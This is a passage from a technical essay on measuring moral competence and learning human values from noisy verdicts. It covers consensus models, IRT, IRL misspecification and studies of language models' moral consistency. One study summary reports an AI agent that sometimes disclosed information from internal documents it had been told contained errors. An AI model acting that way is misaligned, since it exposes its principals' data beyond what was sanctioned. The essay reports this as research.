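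Two of the researchers later extended the analysis to 26 experiments, most of which had about ten dilemmas in each condition. Some dilemmas involved gruesome killings. Others were more realistic, such as setting small forest fires to prevent a large one, and others pitted good consequences against a specific rule, such as not lying under oath. The researchers grouped the experiments by type of dilemma rather than by whether participants had been asked for moral verdicts or choices, and they called the answers both "verdicts" and "choices".

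When both answers were equally likely, the estimated difference in response time was almost exactly zero, and the confidence interval rules out an average difference of more than about 4%. This is good evidence against the theory that utilitarian answers generally require people to override an earlier reaction, though the theory may still hold for a few dilemmas. The researchers acknowledge that the simple Rasch model's assumptions are surely false, particularly for very easy and very difficult dilemmas, where people may never become completely predictable. The false assumptions matter less for a test that focuses on the middle of the curve.

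People took about 7% longer to answer per unit of ability, whereas the difficulty of the dilemma had no clear effect on response time. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that people who give utilitarian answers tend to be more reflective and more accurate on logic and arithmetic problems. They suggest that some kinds of education may promote both reflection and utilitarian views. If so, the correlation wouldn't be evidence that those views are correct, though a utilitarian might still take it to show that ability measures moral competence.

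A random-walk simulation reproduced the main patterns by having people with higher ability need more evidence before answering. Needing more evidence means having a higher β in this model, so people who lean towards utilitarian answers may also be somewhat more reliable. But the simulation was chosen to resemble the pooled data and wasn't fitted to individuals, so this is only a suggestion.

### Easy cases and consensus

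Without an answer key, a researcher could test people on cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, but these easy cases give poor estimates of β because most errors on them are lapses. At a gap of 5, someone with β = 1 errs 0.7% of the time, and someone with β = 2 almost never does. If the person with the higher β also lapses on 2% of cases and guesses on those, they err 1% of the time and look like the worse judge. Wide agreement also doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, since slavery was once widely accepted.

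Consensus models use patterns of agreement to estimate how accurate each person is. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed one for doctors who assess the same patients when nobody knows the patients' true condition. The method begins with a guess at the correct answers based on the doctors' votes, then estimates each doctor's error rates by comparing their answers with that guess. It uses these error rates to improve the guess and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

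A simple version for yes-or-no questions needs only a little algebra. Suppose that judge i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is correct, and that the judges err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(i and j agree) = pᵢ·pⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)·(1 − pⱼ)

Let eᵢ be 2pᵢ − 1, where pᵢ is judge i's accuracy, so that eᵢ is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. Doubling the probability that judges i and j agree and subtracting one gives eᵢ·eⱼ. With three judges, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to work out each judge's accuracy. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so e₁ is the square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.8, and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

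The researcher can use this method without knowing any of the correct answers, but has to assume that the judges are usually right, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreement as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem in ethics. Suppose three judges apply their society's moral code correctly 95% of the time, but the code is right in only 60% of cases. Each judge is then right 59% of the time. They agree with each other on 90.5% of cases, so the method estimates that each is 95% accurate. A fourth judge who is always right agrees with each of the others on only 59% of cases, so the method estimates that this judge is only 60% accurate.

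Cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986, uses nearly the same mathematics for a more modest purpose. Anthropologists use it to find out what a community believes, such as which illnesses are contagious, and how well each member knows those beliefs. "Competence" in this theory is the probability that a person knows the community's answer without guessing. For yes-or-no questions, it is the quantity e in the calculation above.

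The theory would be useful for learning what a society considers wrong, but a person who knows the local morality may still reject it. Researchers who use the theory also check whether a single set of answers can explain the agreement they observe. That check may detect a society split into two moral camps, but not a mistake that both camps share.

### Judging arguments instead of acts

Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test doesn't count any verdict on an act as correct. Each person reads two stories, one about a doctor who ends a dying woman's life at her request. For each story, they give a moral verdict on what the character did, then rate six arguments for the decision and six against it from −4 to +4. The six arguments on each side correspond to psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

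The score is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that is due to the stage of the arguments. People who rate arguments mainly by whether they support their own verdict score low. The table gives a simplified example with only two levels of argument and one argument of each kind:

| Argument | Dana | Eli | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stage, own side | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lower stage, own side | −1 | 3 | 2 |
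| Higher stage, other side | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Lower stage, other side | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Score | 100 | 0 | 20 |

This score measures whether people can recognize a good argument against their own view, which β does not. But it also measures consistency, so Dana would still have scored 100 if she had given the lower-stage arguments 3 and the higher-stage ones −1. Lind found that people generally prefer the higher stages, so this may rarely matter in practice.

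The test also needs someone to decide which arguments are better. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that Kohlberg's stages undervalue caring for particular people. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the stages to analyse language models' explanations, but it compares them with the usual distribution of stages among humans and doesn't treat the stages as the correct account of morality. Models can also appear more advanced than they are. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), their results on the Defining Issues Test, another Kohlberg-based questionnaire, get substantially worse when the language or prompt changes.

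### Judges who notice more than the model

A fitted β can also be low because the modeller left out something the judge considers. Suppose a judge chooses which of two patients should get a kidney, weighing the years of life each would gain against how long each has waited, and never makes a mistake. The modeller records only the years of life, and the gap in years is worth 1 unit in every pair. If waiting time outweighs that gap in 30% of the pairs, the judge appears to be wrong 30% of the time, and the fitted β is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Another judge who considers only years of life, and also makes no mistakes, gets an infinite β.

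If waiting time is morally relevant, the judge with the lower β is the better one. This judge would give the same verdicts on a retest, which would show that they aren't careless. But weighing more factors could make people genuinely less consistent, as Keswani and colleagues' participants who used many features seemed to be. A developer who keeps only the labellers with the highest β may therefore be selecting people who follow simple rules.

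*Discerning What Matters* (2025) treats the ability to pick out the morally relevant facts as a prerequisite for moral skill. In its first experiment, language models generally outperformed non-expert humans on standard vignettes. The paper warns that such tests probably overestimate the models, because the vignettes present the relevant facts already separated from the rest.

### Consistent answers from language models

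Whoever runs a language model partly sets its β by choosing the temperature, 1/β. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each one by the Boltzmann formula at that temperature.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 everyday conflicts from Reddit and asked who was at fault. At a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in three identical runs for 96.1% of the conflicts, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%. If there had been only two possible verdicts and every conflict had been equally hard, these rates would imply that β times the gap was about 4.3 for GPT-4.1 and 3.0 for DeepSeek V3. Raising the temperature to 1 wouldn't change what GPT-4.1 has learned about ethics, but it would cut the 4.3 to 1.7 and the three-run agreement from 96% to about 61%, assuming that a single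 token settles the verdict.

Consistency across identical runs was also a poor predictor of other kinds of stability. On a sample of 100 conflicts, the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts, more than any other model, while DeepSeek V3 changed 19%. Retelling a conflict from another point of view changed 24% of verdicts across all four models.

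Inconsistency limits accuracy because, if each conflict has only one correct verdict, at least one of two different verdicts on the same conflict must be wrong. The four models disagreed in pairs about 29% of the time on average, so their average accuracy can't have been above about 85%, although some of them were more consistent than that. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might do better.

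Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine more recent models as agents in three scenarios. The agent monitored a chemical leak in one, dealt with a confused elderly customer in another, and answered questions about a financial company's data policy in the third. The agents had to act or decline to act, so the outcomes were choices, although the paper calls them verdicts. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of stakes, and ran each version 100 times.

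Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted 99 percentage points more often with one wording of a scenario than with another, so it must have acted in at least 99% of runs with the first and at most 1% with the second. A retest that used only one of these wordings would have found almost perfect consistency. For eight of the nine models, the rate of acting differed by more than 50 points between paraphrases of at least one scenario.

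Libert and colleagues also added facts that made one option better for everyone involved and permitted by every authority, which gave them a small set of cases with an agreed answer. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely decisive in the ambiguous cases but picked the agreed option only about seven times in ten. In some runs it still chose to disclose information from internal documents after being told that they contained errors. GPT-5.4 always picked the agreed option even though its choices in the ambiguous cases were unstable, so consistency in those cases was not a reliable guide to accuracy.

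The paper combines four measures into a score for moral competence: stability across paraphrases, a steady response to rising stakes, decisiveness, and picking the agreed option. No model averaged above 0.75 out of 1. The score is hard to interpret, partly because the researchers calculate decisiveness after averaging over paraphrases. A model that answers every wording with certainty, but gives different answers to different wordings, can therefore look as indecisive as one that answers at random. The researchers warn that training models to raise the score might favour rigid rules, which would repeat the problem with rewarding judges who consider only one factor.

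Libert and colleagues consider two explanations for the instability. The models might have a stable policy that the wording obscures, or they might have no underlying policy. A noise model would have a hidden V to estimate only in the first case. Averaging over paraphrases wouldn't settle the question, because the answers would have an average in either case.

Developers can also train consistency directly. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small language model argue about dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged to be best. They then tested it on several benchmarks:

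| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever was telling the story, from both sides | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Fables whose moral it identified correctly out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The answers to the ambiguous dilemmas are choices between two actions, while siding with the storyteller is a moral verdict. Training halved the inconsistency without improving the other results. Even this much training wasn't necessary, since showing the original model four chosen examples reduced the changes to 2.1%, and four arbitrary examples reduced them to 4.3%. The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, but two variations of the method produced a similar pattern.

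A model is consistent in a more demanding sense if all its answers could come from maximizing one utility function. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested 39 older models for this on five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the models picked a combination of answers from a different limited set. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random responders, compared with about two expected by chance. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Seror cautions that this kind of coherence may be imitation and doesn't establish moral understanding.

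Another option is to compare models with people. *Position* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks mainly assess whether models reproduce the distribution of human values. This treats popular opinion as the correct answer, with all the problems of a consensus model. It can also reward changes that have little to do with judging well. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) randomly disabled parts of 32 models' attention mechanisms while the models answered Moral Machine dilemmas. At the higher of two settings, 24 of the models moved closer to average human preferences. They didn't become noticeably less certain about individual dilemmas, but their answers varied more from one dilemma to another. The disruption may simply have weakened a tendency to favour one answer.

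The considerations that models identify provide more direct evidence of competence. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), frontier models wrote rubrics for analysing moral cases that covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people. The paper concludes that earlier work had overstated the models' weaknesses. Because these results measure which considerations a model identifies, they avoid treating a judge with few considerations as reliable. But a model can list the right considerations and still weigh them badly, and the rubrics don't test whether its verdicts are correct.

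## What a learner infers when the noise model is wrong, and how to repair it

If people are biased towards one answer and the noise model has no term for the bias, the learner includes the bias in its estimate of moral value. Suppose act A is morally better than act B by 1 unit, but A involves intervening, and people are biased against intervening by 1.5 units. With β at 1, the log-odds of a verdict for A are 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so 38% of verdicts favour A. A learner that fits the Bradley-Terry model to these verdicts without a bias term estimates the difference in moral value as −0.5, and so ranks B above A.

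Collecting more verdicts makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. The table assumes that the learner starts with an uninformative prior over the gap and that people's remaining errors are independent.

| Verdicts collected | Expected verdicts for A | Estimated gap (95% interval) | Belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | −0.5 (−1.8 to 0.8) | 22% |
| 100 | 38 | −0.5 (−0.9 to −0.1) | 0.8% |
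| 1,000 | 378 | −0.5 (−0.63 to −0.37) | less than one in a trillion |

More reliable people would make the problem worse. If β were 4 and the learner knew it, 88% of verdicts would favour B, and the learner would become equally sure after about a seventh as many verdicts.

### The closest hypothesis

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when all of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are false, it generally converges on whichever of them comes closest to the process that produced the data. To see why, suppose a fraction p of people say that A is better and some hypothesis predicts a fraction q. On average, each verdict adds p·ln(q) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q) to the logarithm of that hypothesis's likelihood. This is greatest when q equals p. For any other q it falls short of the maximum by:

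D = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose two hypotheses have Kullback-Leibler divergences D₁ and D₂ from the true process. After n verdicts, the odds in favour of the first over the second change by a factor of about e^(n·(D₂ − D₁)), so the learner comes to favour the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

Suppose the learner in the example considers only two gaps, +1 and −1, which predict that 73% and 27% of verdicts will be for A. The real figure is 38%, so both are wrong, but the divergence is 0.273 for +1 and only 0.028 for −1. After 100 verdicts, the learner's odds favor −1 by more than 40 billion to 1.

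"Closest" here means closest in predicted verdicts, and D does not measure how far a hypothesis is from the moral truth. A developer can sometimes tell from a poor fit that the model is wrong. But a learner that considers every possible gap will predict exactly 38%, so the developer cannot detect this mistake from the fit.

### Why verdicts alone can't separate values from errors

Estimating the bias along with the gap does not by itself repair the learner's inference, because verdicts depend only on the sum of the two. A gap of 1 with a bias of −1.5 fits the verdicts as well as a gap of −0.5 with no bias, so only the learner's prior beliefs can favour one over the other.

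Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. Even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, every reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce that behaviour. Whatever an agent then does on the person's behalf, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the evidence.

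Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be: the person values nothing and just behaves this way, values exactly what they do in each situation, or values the opposite and always does the worst thing. Reversing the sign of the true reward function and adjusting the planner to match also gives an explanation about as simple as the true one.

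The true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record many details about human error. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer but don't prove it, and their results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. Still, the ambiguity of sign alone defeats a learner that relies on simplicity.

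The argument also applies to moral verdicts, because it doesn't depend on the behaviour being a choice. Someone who calls theft wrong might be reporting a sincere view, repeating a phrase they don't mean, or mistakenly saying the opposite of what they value. The problem is worse for a moral realist, because even a perfect account of a person's values wouldn't establish whether those values are correct.

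Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't tell a learner which values are likely or what counts as a mistake, so the learner also needs normative assumptions about these. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally. Some are much safer than others. Almost everyone would accept that printing an option on the left can't make it morally better, but many would deny that doing harm is morally equivalent to allowing it.

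### Which wrong noise models do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a learner that assumes a single model of behaviour will infer a good enough reward function. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and settles on a reward function that reproduces the data exactly.

A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can identify the best course of action as long as people take it more often than any other and sometimes take each of the others. Their errors can otherwise follow any pattern. To rank the inferior courses of action as well, the learner needs people to follow the Boltzmann formula, though their β may differ from the one it assumed. A learner that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any departure of either kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)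 extends these exact conditions to wider classes of models.

For a verdict on a single act, the weaker condition requires a majority to call wrong acts wrong and permissible acts permissible. A strong bias violates it, as in the opening example. Lapses violate only the stronger condition, but this can matter for decisions that involve risk. Suppose β is 1 and people choose between the two verdicts at random on 10% of cases. A learner with no lapse term will place an act that is 1 unit below the threshold of permissibility at 0.89 units below, and an act that is 4 units below at only 2.65. It still ranks the two acts correctly. But suppose it must either commit the lesser wrong for certain or take a 30% risk of committing the graver one. It will compare a shortfall of 0.89 with an expected shortfall of 0.79 and take the risk. The true values are 1 and 1.2, so it should have committed the lesser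 wrong.

Even the weaker guarantee doesn't fully hold for comparisons, because a single scale may not reproduce the verdicts exactly. Suppose A is morally the best of three acts, B is second and C is worst. B and C differ in only one respect, so 95% of people correctly favour B over C. A is a different kind of act, and only 51% favour it over B and 60% over C. The majority is right about every pair. But if the learner sees equal numbers of verdicts on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model places B half a unit above A, because the large majority for B over C raises B's score.

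Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the function ranks all courses of action correctly. They prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to an error arbitrarily close to 1, for the Boltzmann model and for any other model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. This result describes the worst case. For example, if the share of verdicts favouring A over B falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the learner switches from ranking A higher to ranking B higher. Their measure ignores the overall size of the values, so reversing a tiny gap counts as a complete error when it is the only gap. The result is a good reason to distrust inferences from closely divided moral verdicts, but it's much less worrying when 95% of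 people agree.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a learner has no guarantee of accuracy if it is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to. Discounting matters little for a verdict on a finished act whose consequences are stated in the questionnaire, but people may not believe those consequences would follow. Someone who doubts that a heavy man's body would stop a trolley may condemn pushing him for that reason, and a learner that assumes the person believes the description will infer a stronger objection to killing than the person has.

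Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also show that small, adversarially chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models of people should lead to more accurate rewards. They support this with simulated and human data from control tasks, which involve choices rather than verdicts.

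Skalse and Abate object to two of these assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases. The other, strong log-concavity, requires roughly that the fit worsen quickly as the learner moves away from the best reward function. They call this condition opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, since functions that put the reward gap between two acts at 0.01 and −0.01 can be close together but rank the acts in opposite orders.

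We can check the second assumption in the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 1, a change from 50% to 51% agreement raises the inferred gap by 0.04, whereas a change from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70. The proportional guarantee is therefore plausible for contested cases, although small errors in the noise model can reverse the direction of the gap there. The guarantee is weak for clear cases, where such errors can distort the size of the gap because a few careless answers greatly change how bad an act appears.

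The damage is probably serious in practice too. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a learner tried to infer the rewards of people with various irrationalities. When the learner knew which irrationality a person had, its accuracy varied from one irrationality to another, but wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise reduced accuracy by far more than this variation. In one example, a short-sighted person walks towards a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. The learner infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the larger one. A learner could make the same mistake about a person who approves of a policy after considering only its first year.

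### Bias and lapse terms

A researcher can measure a bias in the same way as a tendency to answer "yes", by comparing two versions of a case that reverse the bias but keep the values the same. In the opening example, the second version might make A the outcome of doing nothing and B the outcome of intervening. The log-odds of a verdict for A then rise from −0.5 to 2.5. The average of the two log-odds is the true gap of 1, and half their difference is the bias of 1.5.

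This works only if the gap is the same in both versions, and anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would deny that. The method is much more convincing for features that nobody considers morally relevant, such as position and question wording.

Lapses need a different term. If people lapse with probability λ and then press one of two buttons at random:

P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−β·(V(A) − V(B))))

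With a lapse term, the error rate levels off at λ/2 instead of falling to zero, so very easy cases are the best way to estimate λ. The term mainly protects the learner from overreacting to a few careless answers. At β = 1 and a gap of 10, the plain model gives a mistaken verdict a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so one slip can outweigh a lot of good evidence for the true values. With λ at 10%, the probability is about 1 in 20.

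Noise-robust training for language models often uses the same idea. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan adapted direct preference optimization to data in which some labels are reversed at random. Reversing 5% of labels has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as a lapse rate of 10%. Their correction requires the developer to know or guess the reversal rate, and it doesn't help with a bias, which reverses some kinds of label much more often than others.

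A lapse term can also lead a learner to mistake sincere moral views for inattention. Suppose someone refuses to approve of killing one person however many lives it would save. A model in which value grows with the number of lives saved assigns this refusal a lower probability as that number rises, until inattention becomes the most likely explanation. Repeating the case would help, because a principled refusal will recur, unlike most lapses.

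### A separate β for each person

Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β doesn't affect the ranking concerns a single β. Estimating β for each person can still be useful, because if a learner pools people with different βs, the combined verdicts no longer follow the Boltzmann formula. Suppose half the judges have a β of 0.5 and the other half a β of 3, and all share the same values. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for everyone will estimate a gap of 1 as 1.3 and a gap of 4 as 2.8, and so conclude that the second gap is only about twice as large as the first.

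With a separate β for each person, the learner can also give more weight to reliable people. If the gap between A and B is 1 unit, whichever is better, one verdict for A from someone with a β of 3 outweighs five verdicts for B from people with a β of 0.5. To estimate these βs, the learner needs many verdicts from each person. It must also assume something about the person's values, because verdicts determine only the product of β and the gap. The learner should err toward low estimates, since Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

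β may also need to vary with the type of question. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations suggest that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable, and less informative when they are reliable. These were choices in a navigation task, but there is no obvious reason why people should be equally reliable at ranking two acts and at deciding whether one act is wrong. A learner that knew both βs could ask whichever question would tell it more.

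None of this protects the learner from someone who is reliably wrong, and a high β gives that person more influence. If people also differ in their values, the learner needs to estimate each person's values as well as their β. When Keswani and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on moral verdicts from all their participants together, it predicted individuals' verdicts less accurately than models they trained separately for each person.

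### Learning how people simplify a case

Some of the noise a learner infers may come from a poor model of people's values. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to reduce this error by modelling the shortcuts people take. In earlier interviews about who should get a kidney, some people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient. A model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight would misrepresent both groups.

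Their model has two stages. In the first, an editing rule turns each feature into a score, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less weight to each additional unit. The rule for one feature can depend on the value of another. In the second stage, a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry combines the scores. The learner estimates only the editing rules from a person's verdicts.

Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from axioms about H(x, y), the probability of favouring x over y:

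- Complementarity: H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x), so the order of the options makes no difference.
- Weak transitivity: H(x, z) is a continuous function of H(x, y) and H(y, z). Someone who knows how often a person favours x over y and y over z can therefore work out how often they favour x over z.
- Codomain span: for any x and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some option y for which H(x, y) equals that probability.
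- Noninteractive compositionality: the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one separately. A weaker version exempts chosen features that alter how people treat the others.

The first three axioms imply that each option has a score h and that H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y)), where σ is a symmetric S-shaped curve. The fourth axiom implies that h is a sum of one score per feature. The curve needn't be logistic, so Thurstone's model with normal errors also qualifies. Cousins and colleagues get the Bradley-Terry model by adding Luce's axiom that a new option leaves the odds between existing options unchanged.

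These axioms are weaker than Luce's, but not as weak as the paper suggests. Weak transitivity alone doesn't assume that a person's preferences come from a single utility function, as the paper notes, but its theorem shows that the first three axioms together imply a single scale. The model therefore can't represent two acts that people find hard to compare. Complementarity also rules out any tendency to prefer an option because it is on the left.

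The researchers tested the model on comparative moral verdicts that Boerstler and colleagues had published in 2024. Participants saw two patients and clicked on "Patient A should get the kidney" or the equivalent for Patient B. The 15 participants in Study One saw patients' dependents, life gained, alcohol consumption and crimes. The 40 participants in Study Two saw five features, including waiting time and obesity. After the researchers removed repeated cases and sessions with failed attention checks, an average of about 383 verdicts per person remained in Study One and 330 in Study Two.

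For each participant, the researchers trained the models on 70% of the verdicts and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 20 different splits. They also simulated five people who followed rules of thumb, such as favouring whichever patient has dependents and using the other features only to break ties.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model with Bradley-Terry probabilities | 90% | 90% | 89% |
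| Two-stage model without probabilities | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network for the values | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Neural network classifier | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model clearly beat logistic regression only on the simulated people, whom the researchers had designed to use such shortcuts. On real verdicts the difference was at most 1 percentage point, while accuracy varied by several points between participants. This is weak evidence that the model describes how people think, though the participants may have been too inconsistent for any model to do much better.

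The comparison provides even less evidence about the noise. Logistic regression on the differences between patients' features is itself a Bradley-Terry model, in which each patient's value is a weighted sum of their features. In Study Two it reached 89% accuracy, whereas the version with a neural network reached only 78%, perhaps because a few hundred verdicts are too few to train the network. Both used the same noise formula, so the difference came from how they represented values. Removing the probabilities from the two-stage model hardly changed its accuracy.

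The model's main advantage is that people can read it. For one participant in Study One, it inferred that past crimes hardly mattered, that having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and that life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. It predicted 78% of this person's verdicts, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. Someone could show the participant these rules and ask whether they accept them, which is hard to do with a neural network. Cousins and colleagues say user studies still need to test this benefit.

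They also acknowledge that real people violate their axioms, and that the axioms may describe how people would ideally like to decide. A model that assumes that order has no effect can't learn order effects as moral values, which is useful if those effects are mistakes. It still needs balanced data, because a bias towards choosing the patient on the left will distort the estimated scores if the better patient is on the left more often.

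### Response times

Response times could help most where verdicts tell a learner least about the gap. In the random walk with a five-step lead, a person whose steps each favour the better option with 75% probability chooses it 99.6% of the time, after an average of 10 steps. At 90%, they choose it 99.998% of the time, after about 6 steps. A learner would need thousands of verdicts to tell these cases apart by error rate, but far fewer response times.

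To use this information, the learner needs accurate timings and must allow for how long each person takes to read and click. Cousins and colleagues tested a drift-diffusion model, a continuous version of the random walk, on the same kidney verdicts. It predicted 89% of them in Study One and 88% in Study Two, about the same as logistic regression, which ignored the times. Response times therefore added little to predicting which patient people would favour. They may still improve estimates of the size of the gap, but this test didn't measure that.

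Response times won't correct the sign in the opening example, because people may reach the worse answer quickly and confidently if the bias enters at every step of their thinking.

### Allowing for shared errors

A learner can also allow for something unknown that may have pushed everyone in the same direction, by adding a shared term to the log-odds for each wording of a question and putting a prior on its size. Suppose β is 1 and the shared term has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Unlimited verdicts on a single wording of the opening example would establish that the log-odds are −0.5, but the learner would still give A a 37% chance of being better. Without the shared term, that probability would fall to practically zero.

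Researchers can estimate the size of the shared term by varying the wording, the order of the cases or the society in which they recruit people. According to the formula for the effective number of verdicts, adding a new wording or society usually increases that number more than adding people to an existing one.

This repair fails when every wording shares the same error. Suppose the researcher tries ten wordings and the bias against intervening appears in all of them. The average log-odds are still −0.5, but the learner assumes that the errors in different wordings are unrelated and mostly cancel. Its belief that A is better falls from 37% to about 15%, so the extra wordings have again made it more confident in the wrong answer.

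### Asking for reasons

A learner also can't tell from verdicts alone why someone changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues' most consistent participants came to rely on fewer features over their sessions. If they grew tired and stopped reading everything, a learner should trust their earlier verdicts, but if they worked out what they cared about, it should trust the later ones. People who kept using many features and changing their answers may not yet have settled views, or may think such grave decisions call for weighing everything each time.

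These explanations call for opposite repairs. A learner can give more weight to recent verdicts, which makes sense if people have improved their views but wastes data if the changes are random. Noise-robust training suits random changes but could treat a change of view as a series of errors. The choice matters because prediction errors were considerably higher for the least stable participants. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation applied to an individual, even with several sessions of data, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. At the end of the study, participants who had completed all five sessions ranked the features and described their strategy in words.

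A more direct method is to show people their own conflicting verdicts. In the opening example, a researcher could present both versions of the case and ask whether it matters that A requires intervening in one and not in the other. If a participant says it doesn't, then at least one of their verdicts was wrong by their own standards, and the learner has some basis for calling the 1.5 units a bias. If they say that causing harm is worse than allowing it, the learner should count at least some of those units as part of the participant's values.

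People's explanations can also be wrong. People may invent a principle to defend an answer they gave on impulse, or call a difference irrelevant because the researcher seems to expect it. And asking for reasons can establish only what a person thinks on reflection. If everyone still objected to intervening after reflection, a learner that adopted their view would still conclude that B is better, and a moral realist who thinks A is better would say they were all wrong.
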